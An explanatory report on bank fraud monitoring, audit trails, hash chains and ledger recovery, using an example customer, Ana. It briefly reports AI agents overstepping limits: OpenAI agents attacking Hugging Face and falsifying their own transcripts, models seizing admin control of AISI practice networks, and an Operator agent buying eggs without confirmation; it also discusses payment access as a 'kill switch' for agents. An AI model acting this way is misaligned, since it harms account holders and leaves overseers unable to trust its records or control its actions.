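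The four days are of little use once a payment has settled. Ana's 6,000 settled immediately, so North could have delayed it only if its software had stopped it in the first seconds. The British power therefore gives people time to correct the software's false alarms but doesn't help with the frauds it misses.

### Monitoring without a duty to prevent

American rules changed in 2026 for payments over the ACH network, which carries much of the country's wages and bill payments. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, had previously required fraud screening only for debits that customers approve online and for the tiny test payments that verify an account. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* sets out the new duties, which took effect on 20 March for the largest participants and all banks that send payments, and on 19 June for everyone else except consumers.

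Each participant must have procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments suspected of being unauthorised, as when a thief takes over an account, or of being authorised under "False Pretenses". This newly defined term means that the fraudster lied about who he was, whom he represented or who owned the receiving account. It covers fake invoices and impersonated bosses, but not scams involving shoddy or non-existent goods.

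The new category reflects a change in the crime. When the first phase began, Nacha (2026) wrote that attention had long been on unauthorised debits, which pull money out of an account, but that the most significant threats now involve fraud that gets money sent out of it.

Receiving banks now have to monitor payments too, which may be the most useful part of the change. When Ana sent the 6,000, North Bank could see that she was paying somebody new, and South Bank could see that an empty account had suddenly received a large sum. Under Nacha's rules, a receiving bank that suspects a payment can contact the sender's bank, delay its customer's access to the money, or return it.

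These duties are limited, however. Participants need not check a payment before processing it, though Nacha acknowledges that checking beforehand gives the best chance of preventing fraud. They need to review their procedures only once a year. The rules do not oblige them to prevent fraud, and do not change how liability is divided. The thief who stole from Ana took five minutes to move the 5,000 on, so a bank could comply fully and still discover the theft only after he had done so.

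### What two banks know together

The best way to reduce false alerts without missing more fraud is to find better evidence, some of which other banks hold. Suppose the receiving bank can supply a second warning sign for the 10,899 alerts from ordinary times, and that this sign is present for 80% of the frauds and 2% of the honest payments. If the two signs are independent, 720 frauds and 200 honest payments show both, so the share of true alerts rises from 8% to 78%. A bank would do better to block the payments with both signs and review the rest more slowly than to ignore the rest, which would let another 180 frauds through.

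Real warning signs are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller, but still large enough to explain why banks want to share data and why legal doubts about sharing are harmful. Firms told the FCA in 2024 that Britain had no legal framework or platform for sharing information about delayed payments at the moment a customer submits them. The FCA eventually encouraged banks to share information within data protection law, rather than expecting them to.

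Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from lawsuits when they exchange information about suspected money laundering. Many banks had been reluctant to use it for fraud, but in June 2026 the U.S. Treasury issued guidance confirming that suspected fraud qualifies. According to American Banker, a bank need not first show that anyone has laundered the proceeds. According to *Beyond AML*, by the law firm Sidley, banks may exchange data such as device identification numbers and alerts from their own monitoring systems, even while the suspected activity is still going on.

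Banks must register before they can take part, and may use what they learn only against money laundering and the crimes behind it. According to Qasim, smaller banks have complained that larger ones respond too slowly to urgent requests, and real-time sharing should help.

The legal protection may be weaker than the guidance suggests. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than thirty years at a federal bank regulator, told American Banker that the statute covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that no court has tested the Treasury's reading. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. Banks have asked Congress to put the protection into law.

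### When the customer's own agent logs in

So far, the payment instruction has come from either Ana or somebody trying to rob her. Most of the agents that Axios reported in American bank accounts were neither the account holder nor a thief.

An agent like this passes authentication because the customer gave it her credentials. It is much harder to tell whether she consented to a particular payment. She may have told the agent to "sort out the bills" without thinking about what that allowed. In 2025, a Washington Post journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a priority fee and a tip, without asking him to confirm. Monitoring systems would probably not flag a grocery order that small.

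Honest agents can also make monitoring worse by setting off false alerts, since their habits may differ from those of people. If agents made 1% of the honest payments in the calculation above and the system flagged one in twenty of those payments, false alerts would rise by about half, and the share of true alerts would fall from 8% to under 6%.

The banks' difficulties went well beyond false alerts, according to Mills' unnamed sources. Banks struggled to distinguish a person from a bot, and many could not work out whether a customer had directed what an agent was doing in her account. The executive quoted earlier admitted that an invited agent can be hard to tell from an intruder. These problems are separate, because a bank that could spot every bot would still not know which ones had the account holder's consent.

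Several banks responded by blocking agents. Morgan Stanley did so, though it denied having seen any rogue agents. It may have acted as a precaution, and it may not regard an agent that a customer let in as rogue. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not allow outside agents to log in to accounts or make transactions, although customers can still give some data-sharing services read-only access. JPMorgan Chase also said that it would block agents from client accounts.

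Security is probably not the banks' only motive for keeping agents out. Albu notes that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Keeping agents out therefore helps a bank hold on to cheap deposits as well as protecting its customers from some thefts. This is a reason to be careful about accepting the banks' account of how bad the problem is, particularly when it comes from anonymous executives, though it doesn't make the security worries false.

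Bank of America believes that a human should approve money leaving an account, and is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments they make. If approval were required, the bank would no longer have to infer Ana's consent to a payment from the fact that she once shared a password. An agent could prepare the rent payment and Ana could confirm it on her phone. She would lose some of the convenience that made her want an agent, and she might still approve a payment that a fraudster had talked her into, but an agent could not have bought the eggs without the journalist's approval.

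### Payment access as an off switch

A year before the Axios report, Peter Denton proposed in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) that access to payments be treated as a control on agents in general. He works in the Bank of England's payments operations division and was writing on the Bank's staff blog, so the views are his own and not Bank policy.

He starts by observing that money makes an agent more capable, because the agent can hire people for tasks it cannot do, rent more computing power or buy advertising. An agent running on rented computers in several countries may have no single machine to switch off. But payments flow through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which can monitor and refuse transactions. Governments already use these firms to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws. Cutting an agent off from them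 could therefore serve as a "kill switch", which the authorities could reverse if their fears proved exaggerated.

Denton suggests a two-tier system that leaves people's control over their own money unchanged but separates and restricts the money that agents can use. Agents' accounts might have to be registered, and might limit how much agents could spend and on what. Somebody could review unusual payments by agents. In high-risk situations, authorities could use powers prepared in advance to deny agents service altogether.

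Registration only covers agents whose owners declare them. An agent that uses Ana's password looks like Ana to North Bank, and the banks in the Axios report could not reliably tell the difference. Registration could still make this problem easier. Today a bank learns little from detecting an agent in an account, because most such agents are there at the customer's invitation. If customers' agents could log in with their own credentials and limits, an agent using a human's login would be suspicious for that reason alone. Banks that only ban agents give honest customers no such alternative, and some of those customers will presumably keep sharing their passwords.

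Denton also considers whether agents could avoid the whole system by using cryptocurrency, which they can hold and spend under pseudonyms without a bank. He replies that most meaningful economic activity, such as hiring and procurement, still involves the regulated financial system, and that agents must use it to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. He adds that even decentralised networks tend to develop large central firms, such as exchanges, which could act as control points. He does not consider this a complete answer and says cryptocurrency's potential for decentralisation should not be dismissed.

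Denton's reply is stronger than he makes it when the money is stolen from a bank account. Whatever the thief does with Ana's 6,000 afterwards, North Bank has to send the first payment, so it has one chance to refuse it. The proposal looks weaker as a general control on AI. Denton writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy, but the hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did not need a bank account.

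## Audit trails: what banks must record and how the record is protected

North Bank released the 6,000 at 10:00. Before it can correct Ana's balance, it has to use its records to show that the money left her account, that somebody else sent it, and that she paid the 500 in rent herself three minutes later. Only some of the records that bank staff may call "logs" could be used to prove these facts.

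### Journal, log and audit trail

An accounting journal lists a bank's financial entries in the order it made them. The ledger holds the same entries sorted by account, with the resulting balances. At 10:00 North recorded a journal entry that reduced both its debt to Ana and its reserves by 6,000. The entry would look the same if Ana had sent the money.

A system log is a list of events that a computer records automatically. North would have many, for its login service, payment software, databases and network equipment. Together they might show that somebody logged in with Ana's password at 9:57 from an unfamiliar phone, added a new payee at 9:58 and submitted the payment at 10:00. But engineers often set up such logs to diagnose faults. The logs may be on different machines with slightly different clocks, and the bank may delete some of them after a few weeks.

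An audit trail connects this material and protects it. For Ana's payment, a good one would link the journal entry to the login session, credentials, phone and any approval, and record any later attempt to change those details.

| Record | What it could show about 10:00 | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting journal | 6,000 went from Ana's account to South Bank | Who sent it |
| System logs | Someone used Ana's password on a new phone | Possibly, which payment that login led to |
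| Audit trail | That login led to that payment, and nobody has altered the record since | Whether Ana was holding the phone |

The journal is more useful against an integrity attack. If an intruder had only overwritten Ana's balance with 4,000, her journal entries would still add up to 10,000, so the ledger and the journal would not match. If the intruder had also forged an entry showing 6,000 going to South Bank, North's books would show 6,000 less in reserves than the central bank's books. Banks routinely compare their figures with those of other institutions, which is called reconciliation. A payment between two North customers is not recorded outside the bank, so North would have to rely on its own records.

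### New York's two duties

A New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) rule comes closest to requiring banks to record every change. *Audit Trail* (2017), in the state's code of regulations (N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs.), requires a firm to securely maintain systems "designed to reconstruct material financial transactions" well enough to support its normal operations and obligations. The firm must also have audit trails designed to detect and respond to cyber attacks that are reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of those operations.

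Both duties apply only "to the extent applicable and based on its Risk Assessment", so a firm has considerable say in what it records. The word "material" narrows them further, since a large bank would hardly notice a loss of 6,000 that would be a disaster for Ana. This has little effect on the first duty, because a bank must record small payments too in order to run its accounts. But a bank could meet the second duty with audit trails designed to catch an intruder who threatened its operations, even if they couldn't detect a thief in one customer's account.

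The retention periods differ too. Proteus Cyber's copy of the regulation requires banks to keep transaction records for at least five years and audit trails for at least three. The National Law Review notes that an earlier version required five years for both. A bank that discovered an intrusion four years later might still have the payment records but not the evidence of who had logged in to make the payments.

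NYDFS's *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2022) defines the firms covered by the regulation as those that need a licence, charter or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services law, even if another agency also regulates them. A bank with only a federal charter falls outside that definition and answers to federal supervisors.

New York revised the regulation through NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). The *NYDFS Regulation Amendments Guide* (2023), a section-by-section review by the consultancy MorganFranklin, lists "No notable changes" for audit trails. The audit trail duties therefore date in substance from 2017, well before anyone had to consider whether an AI agent was using a customer's login.

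### Federal records of money transfers

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, requires banks to record individual transfers so that investigators can follow the money. *Records to be made and retained by banks*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), sets out the rule, which covers funds transfers of $3,000 or more at banks' offices in the United States. The sender's bank must keep details of each payment order it accepts, including the sender's name and address and the amount.

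If Ana's account were in dollars, the 6,000 theft would be over the threshold and the 500 rent payment would be under it. This rule would require North to keep a record of the theft but not of the rent, though North needs both records to work out that she should have 9,500. The rule might not cover the theft either, because its definition of a funds transfer excludes payments through the ACH network and consumer transfers covered by the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A wire transfer would normally count.

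The law also has exemptions for low-risk parties. Wolters Kluwer's *Funds Transfers* lists transfers in which both sender and recipient are banks, securities brokers or government bodies, and transfers a customer makes between her own accounts at one bank. Banks have ample reason to record these transfers for their own accounting, but this law does not require them to.

Banks must keep the records for five years and store them so that they are accessible within a reasonable time, according to FindLaw's *Nature of records and retention period*. The clause does not require tamper-proof storage. This is understandable because the law was written to catch customers who launder money, and they rarely have access to the bank's archive. However, an intruder with administrator privileges might have that access.

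### The securities rule on altered records

Rule 17a-4, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the American rule that deals most precisely with tampering. It covers brokers and dealers in securities and some firms that trade swaps, but not banks as such. It would matter to Ana if she kept her savings in shares.

The eCFR publishes the rule as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Firms must keep the most important records for at least six years. CertFuel's study guide, *Broker-Dealer Books and Records*, lists ledgers and customer account records among these. Firms must keep other records, including bank statements, cash reconciliations and business communications, for three years. Both groups of records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

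A firm that keeps these records electronically can protect them by storing them either in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, often called WORM ("write once, read many"), or in a system that allows changes but keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when it happened and, "if applicable", which individual made it. It must also hold enough information to re-create the original record. According to CertFuel, amendments in 2022 introduced the audit-trail option.

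Suppose a broker's record of Ana's shares changes from 100 to 40. Write-once storage keeps the 100 and can only add the 40 as a later, separate record. Under the audit-trail option, the record itself changes to 40, but the trail should show that it was 100 and who changed it. This option is more convenient for a firm whose records change constantly, but it is reliable only if the trail is, so the firm has to protect the trail from whoever altered the record.

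The rule addresses some of this by requiring the system to verify automatically that its storage processes are complete and accurate, and the firm to have a backup recordkeeping system or some other redundancy in case the original becomes inaccessible. The backup requirement does not specify who should control the copy. If the same administrator can delete the original and the backup, a stolen administrator's password puts them both at risk.

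The rule also sets shorter periods for some evidence that an investigator would want. After eighteen months, firms can discard reports produced to review customer accounts for unusual activity. They must keep written records of any unauthorised access to customer information they detect, and of their response, for three years. The requirement to identify "the individual" who changed a record is hard to apply to a software agent, which is not an individual. A firm might record only the name of the employee whose account the agent was using.

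### Europe leaves the details to the firm

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and most other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is in force, sets detailed standards for doing so. Article 12 covers logging.

Article 12, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024), requires firms to develop, document and use logging procedures as part of their safeguards against intrusion and data misuse. Each firm must identify which events it will log, including broad categories such as access control and system changes, and decide how long to keep the logs and how to secure them. The logs must be detailed enough for the firm to detect anomalous activity effectively. Firms must also protect logs against tampering and deletion, and synchronise their clocks so that records from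 different systems can be put in the right order. If North's payment system ran four minutes behind its login service, the logs would show the theft happening before the thief logged in.

The regulation sets no minimum number of years, and it limits how long firms may keep evidence about incidents. A correction published by the Council of the EU shows that they must keep it no longer than its original purpose requires, in proportion to how critical the affected systems are. An American regulator would more typically set a minimum. The European approach has a clear privacy rationale because logs contain a lot of personal data, but a firm may not know which evidence it will need until it discovers the attack.

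| Rule | Who must comply | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.6 | Firms licensed under the state's financial laws | Means of reconstructing material transactions; audit trails for detecting attacks | At least 5 years; at least 3 years |
| Bank Secrecy Act rules | Banks' offices in the United States | Details of covered transfers of $3,000 or more | 5 years |
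| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers, some swap firms | Ledgers and customer accounts; statements and communications | At least 6 years; at least 3 years |
| EU Regulation 2024/1774, Article 12 | Financial firms under DORA | Logs suited to detecting intrusion and misuse | The firm decides |

None of these rules requires a bank to record every change to every account. North would almost certainly have a journal entry for 10:00, because it could not balance its books without one. Its evidence about the login would depend largely on what its own engineers had decided to record.

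### Keeping the record away from the intruder

An intruder who can alter a ledger has reason to alter the logs too. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. Models have also gained administrative control of AISI's practice networks, and that kind of control often includes the power to delete logs on the machines it covers. Protections against log tampering all try to keep some of the evidence where the intruder cannot alter or delete it.

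The simplest protection is separate storage. North's payment system can send a copy of each log record, as soon as it is created, to another machine with its own passwords and administrators. An intruder who later takes over the payment system can stop sending records or send false ones, but cannot change the copies already sent. If records stop arriving, that is also a warning, provided that somebody notices.

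Banks should also split duties among staff. Those who run the payment system should have no power over the log store, and deleting anything from it should require two people's approval, so that one stolen password is not enough to erase records. This protection weakens if an intruder can collect several passwords, and the practice-network tests suggest that AI agents are becoming good at moving from one account to the next.

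Write-once storage prevents anyone from deleting records until the retention period ends. An optical disc that a laser can mark only once does this physically. Many modern systems do it in software, so the bank has to ask who can change the settings.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same value, and even a slightly different input gives a very different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same value.

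A hash chain links the fingerprints, so that each depends on everything before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

Here H is the hash function, and h(n) is the value stored with record n. The system calculates h(n) by combining record n with the value stored for the previous record.

In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each new value is the remainder after multiplying the previous value by 31, adding the amount in the new record and dividing by 997. The starting value is 1, so Ana's opening balance of 10,000 gives 31 + 10,000 = 10,031, which leaves a remainder of 61. Suppose an intruder later changes the 10:00 payment from 6,000 to 600.

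| Record | True amount | Stored value | Amount after tampering | Value recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening balance | 10,000 | 61 | 10,000 | 61 |
| 2. Payment at 10:00 | 6,000 | 912 | 600 | 497 |
| 3. Rent at 10:03 | 500 | 856 | 500 | 952 |

The intruder did not touch the rent in record 3, but the value calculated for it changed anyway, because that calculation starts from the value for record 2. Every later value in the log would change too. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at record 2, where the tampering began.

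(The toy formula would be useless in practice. Changing 6,000 to 5,003 would leave the value at 912, so the alteration would go unnoticed. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values instead of 997, and no such shortcut is known.)

So far, the chain only catches a careless intruder. Because the formula is public, somebody with full control of the log can change record 2, recalculate all the later values and overwrite the old ones. An ordinary computer can do this for a million records in about a second. The values in the log would then be 61, 497 and 952, and the log would be consistent.

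North can prevent this by keeping a recent value somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Suppose that at 10:04 it sends the value 856 to an outside auditor. The intruder can still rewrite the whole log, but the rewritten chain gives 952 at record 3, which doesn't match the auditor's 856. With that one number, the auditor can detect a change to any record up to 10:03, however many there are, without learning anything about Ana's finances.

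The value has to be recent because it protects only log entries made before it. If North sent values out on the hour, and the last one went just before the theft, an intruder who took control of the log at 10:40 could rewrite both of Ana's payments without causing a mismatch. Sending a value every minute would shrink the unprotected period to a minute. Someone also has to make the comparison, because a stored value gives no protection if nobody checks it.

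A mismatch proves that someone changed the log, but it does not show what the log used to contain. North would need an intact copy to find out, and restoring a ledger from copies has its own problems. A hash chain also protects false records, so if an intruder already controlled the payment system when it created a record, the chain will preserve the intruder's version.

### Credentials, not intentions

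Suppose all of this works and North has a complete, untouched audit trail. It shows that someone used Ana's password and the code from her phone to send 6,000 at 10:00. Like the login check, it does not show whether Ana, a thief or an AI agent sent the money.

An unfamiliar phone, a login from another country or a payee added two minutes earlier would suggest a thief, but this evidence is circumstantial, because people also buy new phones and go on holiday. If a caller had talked Ana into making the payment, the trail would show nothing suspicious, only her own phone in her own home. The evidence that she was deceived would be in the phone call, which North never recorded.

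AI agents make it harder to infer from a log what a customer wanted. When an agent logs in with Ana's password, North's log records everything it does as Ana's activity. The best evidence of what she wanted is the instruction she gave the agent, which is held by the company that runs the agent, if anyone has kept it.

The trail also comes too late to stop the payment. Even if North's records of 10:00 were flawless, the 5,000 would still have left South Bank at 10:05. The records can help the police trace the money and Ana get a refund. Thieves can gain time by interfering with what staff see, as those who robbed Bangladesh's central bank did when they hid payment confirmations.

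The logs are also too large for one person to read. Suppose each of the 10 million payments at the bank in the earlier calculation leaves 20 events in various logs. The 20 is invented, and a real system might record far more. That makes 200 million events. A person who read one every second for eight hours a day, without a day off, would need about 19 years.

Once Ana has complained, an investigator can search the log for her account at around 10:00 and read perhaps a few dozen events instead of all of it. Logs are therefore much better for investigating a known payment than for discovering a theft that nobody has reported. To find unreported thefts, banks use software to flag suspicious events, which again raises the problem of false alerts. If the software flagged only one event in 10,000, staff would still have 20,000 to review.

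AI could read more of the records, as it did in METR's investigation, but it makes mistakes. A bank that relied on AI would want to keep the original records so that a person could check any conclusion that led the bank to refuse a refund or accuse an employee.

### When the agent belongs to the bank

Banks now also use their own AI agents, some of which may be able to make payments, and these need audit trails too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed them on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its bank examiners.

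The framework's title, in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading for anyone who knows the term from debates about machines that far surpass human beings. The OCC explains in a footnote that it means the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, as American law defines them, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It took the term from a recent presidential order. A customer-service chatbot counts as super intelligence in this sense. (The OCC adds that it prepared the framework with the help of super intelligence, and that a human reviewed it.)

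The framework fills a gap left by federal guidance on the risks of banks' models. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised that guidance in April 2026 but explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The OCC (2026) said at the time that the agencies planned to ask for information about those systems.

The framework has almost no legal force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and obey existing law. The framework may have more influence in practice. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that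 it shows banks what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows the likely questions will probably prepare answers.

Its reach is also limited, since most American banks have state charters. State agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and their umbrella group had published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

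The OCC groups sixteen components under six headings, and puts documentation and auditability under "Assurance" with testing, outside suppliers and internal audit. These are meant to provide evidence that the controls on an agent continue to work. A log of the agent's actions would be part of that evidence, but an auditor also needs something to compare the log with. This could be a record made before deployment, in which, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may write down what an agent is for, who may invoke it, which systems it can reach, what actions it could take and when a human must review them.

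This lets a bank check its own agents in a way it cannot check its customers. North can look up what it authorised its payment agent to do, but not what Ana intended at 10:00. If the log shows a transfer outside the agent's limits, the transfer was wrong whatever the agent's reasons were. This check works only if the agent cannot change the log or the document that sets its limits.

Under "Resilience", the OCC covers a bank's ability to detect, contain, recover from and remedy an agent's failures while its critical business continues. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test how it would do this for its more consequential or autonomous agents, including how it would suspend them. The plans may also cover outside agents that use the bank's ordinary channels, which would include those that customers have given their passwords to. These steps are all worded as things a bank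 "may" do, so an examiner could ask North whether it has ever practised switching off a payment agent, but could not cite the framework as requiring this.

The framework's most useful idea is probably that an agent's risk depends more on what it can do than on how clever it is. The OCC gives the example of a simple, rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility among the factors a bank could weigh. On that basis, a human should approve an agent's instant payments before they are sent, because even a perfect log would not recover money sent by mistake.

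## Rolling back a damaged ledger

With a good audit trail, North Bank could work out that Ana should have 9,500, but it would still have to correct her balance in the ledger. After an integrity attack, it might have to correct every customer's balance. Database software has long included tools for restoring an earlier correct state after a crash or power failure. These tools work well for such accidents but are nearly useless against a theft like Ana's. They can repair a ledger that an intruder has damaged only if the bank knows when the damage began.

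### Undoing a half-finished change

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that must happen together or not at all. Ana's rent payment is one, because North has to lower what it owes her by 500 and its reserves by 500. If the power failed between the two changes, North's books would not balance.

Databases usually guard against this with a write-ahead log, a file that records each change before the stored ledger changes. In the textbook design, the rent payment adds three entries to the log:

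1. Ana's balance goes from 4,000 to 3,500. The entry keeps both figures.
2. North's reserves fall by 500, again with the old and new figures.
3. A commit record marks the transaction as complete.

The database can copy the new figures into the stored ledger before or after it writes the commit record, but only once the matching log entry is safely on disk. The books then balance whether the machine crashes before or after the commit record is written. If it crashes before, the restarted database finds changes with no commit record and puts the old figures back. If it crashes after, the database applies the new figures again, in case some of them never reached the ledger.

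This kind of undo works only on unfinished transactions. The thief's payment at 10:00 finished normally, so its log entries look like those of any other completed payment.

### Going back to a chosen moment

To go back further, a bank combines an old copy of the ledger with the log. Suppose North copies its whole ledger at midnight and keeps every log entry after that. It can load the midnight copy onto a clean machine, apply the log entries in order and stop at 09:59. Engineers call this point-in-time recovery. The stopping time applies to the whole database, so North cannot use this method to return Ana's account to 09:59 and leave everyone else's at 10:05.

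Banks also keep live copies, typically at a second site that receives each log entry and applies it within moments. If a fire destroys the main site, the second one can take over with almost nothing lost. But if an intruder with an administrator's password changes Ana's balance from 10,000 to 4,000, the second site soon applies that change too. A bank can keep one copy a few hours behind, which preserves the correct balance if somebody notices the attack before that copy applies the change.

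CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) describes a more independent kind of backup, a "non-similar facility" that does the same essential work as the main site using different technology. (CPMI is a committee of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, and IOSCO is the international body of securities regulators.) Participants can send their data separately to each site, so the second does not depend on the first site's records. Devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction can help keep an intruder from moving between the sites. This setup costs money and adds complexity, which may introduce new weaknesses. It would not have helped Ana, because both sites would have received the false instruction and recorded it correctly.

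### Restoring Ana's balance

Suppose North discovers the theft and restores its ledger to 09:59. The central bank, which holds North's reserves, changes nothing.

| Stage | North owes Ana | Change in reserves, North's books | Change in reserves, central bank's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10:05 | 3,500 | −6,500 | −6,500 |
| North restores its ledger to 09:59 | 10,000 | 0 | −6,500 |
| North puts the rent back in | 9,500 | −500 | −6,500 |
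| North records the stolen 6,000 as a loss | 9,500 | −6,500 | −6,500 |

The restored ledger shows Ana with 10,000, although her landlord has already received 500 of that, and it shows North with 6,500 more in reserves than the central bank holds for it. Re-entering the rent payment corrects Ana's balance and reduces the gap in reserves to 6,000. The remaining 6,000 is the stolen money, which is now at South Bank and a third bank. North cannot retrieve it by editing its own ledger, so it has to record a loss or a claim against somebody.

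North could have reached the same result much more easily by crediting Ana with 6,000 instead of rolling back the ledger, since 3,500 plus 6,000 is also 9,500. The credit takes one correcting entry and affects no other customer. When a thief has used a false instruction, a refund therefore achieves everything a rollback would.

The popular claim that banks could simply change the entries back does fit an integrity attack quite well. If an intruder had scrambled every balance at North at 10:00 and no money had left except Ana's rent, North could restore its ledger as of 09:59 and re-enter the rent payment. Ana would have 9,500, both sets of books would show reserves down by 500, and nobody would have lost anything.

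### Putting the genuine payments back

Even then, North would have to re-enter far more than one rent payment. Suppose it handles 10 million payments a day, spread evenly, and takes four hours to find the damage. Restoring the ledger to its 09:59 state would erase about 1.7 million payments. If software could match 99.9% of them with reliable records, staff would still have to sort out about 1,700. At ten minutes each, that would take about 280 hours.

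Replay means applying those payments to the restored ledger again. North must rebuild each entry without sending the money a second time, or Ana's landlord would get another 500. It must also leave out the false payments, because replaying everything after 09:59 on the morning of the theft would return Ana's balance to 3,500. The bank therefore has to tell false instructions from true ones, the same problem it faced when they first arrived, but it now has hours instead of seconds.

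Some genuine payments will be larger than the restored balances can cover. If the intruder raised another customer's balance from 100 to 1,000, and the customer innocently withdrew 800 in cash, the customer is overdrawn by 700 once the balance is corrected. North can easily record the overdraft, but it cannot recover the cash by restoring a database.

A bank may need records from outside to replay lost transactions. According to CPMI-IOSCO, reconciliation after an attack includes comparing a payment system's records with those of its participants, replaying lost transactions and rebuilding positions. South Bank can confirm that it received Ana's rent, but nobody outside North can confirm a payment between two North customers.

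### Recovery time and recovery point

Banks plan recovery around two targets. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can be down before the effects become unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the moment before the disruption to which the bank can recover its data, which determines how much data it may lose. If North had only its midnight copy, was attacked at 10:00 and restored that copy by 14:00, its recovery time would be four hours and its recovery point would be ten hours before the attack. Keeping the log somewhere safe would bring the recovery point to within seconds of the attack, but might not make recovery faster.

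Neither target includes the time it takes to check that the restored data are correct. American federal guidance on contingency planning, which CPMI-IOSCO reproduces, calls this the work recovery time and adds it to the recovery time to calculate how long an outage a firm can tolerate. If North needed four hours to restore its ledger and six to check it, a plan that allowed for an eight-hour outage would fail even if the restoration went well.

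### What European banks must do

Article 11 of DORA, the European Union law behind the logging standards, requires firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after substantial changes to the systems behind critical functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyber attack scenarios and switches to backup systems in the tests, and must have independent internal auditors review the plans.

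Article 12 requires a firm to decide which data to back up and how often, according to how critical or confidential they are. When the firm restores a backup on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system, so that an intruder in the damaged system cannot easily reach the new one. After an incident, the firm must check and reconcile its data, including any it rebuilds from outside sources, to keep data integrity as high as possible. For North, that would mean comparing the restored ledger with records from South Bank and the central bank before relying on it.

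The restored system must be separate from the "source" system, but it is unclear which system that is. In February 2024 somebody asked the European authorities whether it was the live system or the one that stores the backups. EIOPA's *DORA038*, an official answer from the EU's insurance and pensions regulator, notes that the law does not define the term. The cautious course is to keep the restored system separate from both.

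DORA lets each firm choose its own recovery time and recovery point for each function, taking into account how critical the function is and how an outage would affect the market. It sets no maximum outage or data loss for banks. Some small firms, such as exempt payment institutions, follow simpler rules, but they must still have backup and restoration measures and test them regularly.

### The two-hour standard

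Under Principle 17 of the international standards that CPMI and IOSCO published in 2012, payment systems, securities depositories and similar institutions should plan to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of that day. Principle 17 applies to the systems that connect banks rather than to the banks themselves, so North Bank could be offline for much longer without breaching it.

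A two-hour target for resuming operations is demanding but sensible after a power cut, though it may be dangerous after a cyber attack. The Association of Corporate Treasurers reported that guidance from 2016 kept the target and extended it to "extreme, but plausible" attacks, but operators were also to use judgement so that resuming did not increase the risks. *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that some in the industry thought some of the expectations would be difficult and even dangerous to meet.

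In its 2026 toolkit, CPMI-IOSCO partly accepts this criticism. It now warns that simply restarting a system within two hours may return it to the vulnerable state in which the attack occurred. Before resuming, the operator should remove the root cause completely, check the restored data and confirm that the attack has not spread to connected firms. The toolkit also recommends plans for cases in which the operator cannot resume within two hours. However, it is voluntary and leaves the two-hour standard in place.

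AI makes a hasty restart more dangerous. According to the toolkit, attackers using AI can now find weaknesses and develop exploits within hours, whereas defenders used to have days or weeks to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy so cheaply that an attacker with a comparable model could afford to try again as soon as a bank reopened with the same flaw.

CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022) reviewed 37 payment systems and similar institutions in 29 jurisdictions, as they stood in February 2021. Most had adopted the guidance reasonably well, but a few lacked adequate plans for recovering from a cyber attack within two hours. The reviewers called this a serious issue of concern.

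### American guidance and Sheltered Harbor

American regulators have relied more on guidance. In 2015 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which they coordinate, issued a joint statement on destructive malware, which wipes or ruins data. The council told banks to plan for rapid recovery but said it was creating no new regulatory expectations. In 2020 regulators issued a joint paper on operational resilience that gathered existing rules and good practice for the largest banks, again without adding requirements. That same year, according to Dell Technologies, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told banks to consider whether their backups met a standard such as Sheltered Harbor. Dell sells products for that standard, so it has an interest in the endorsement.

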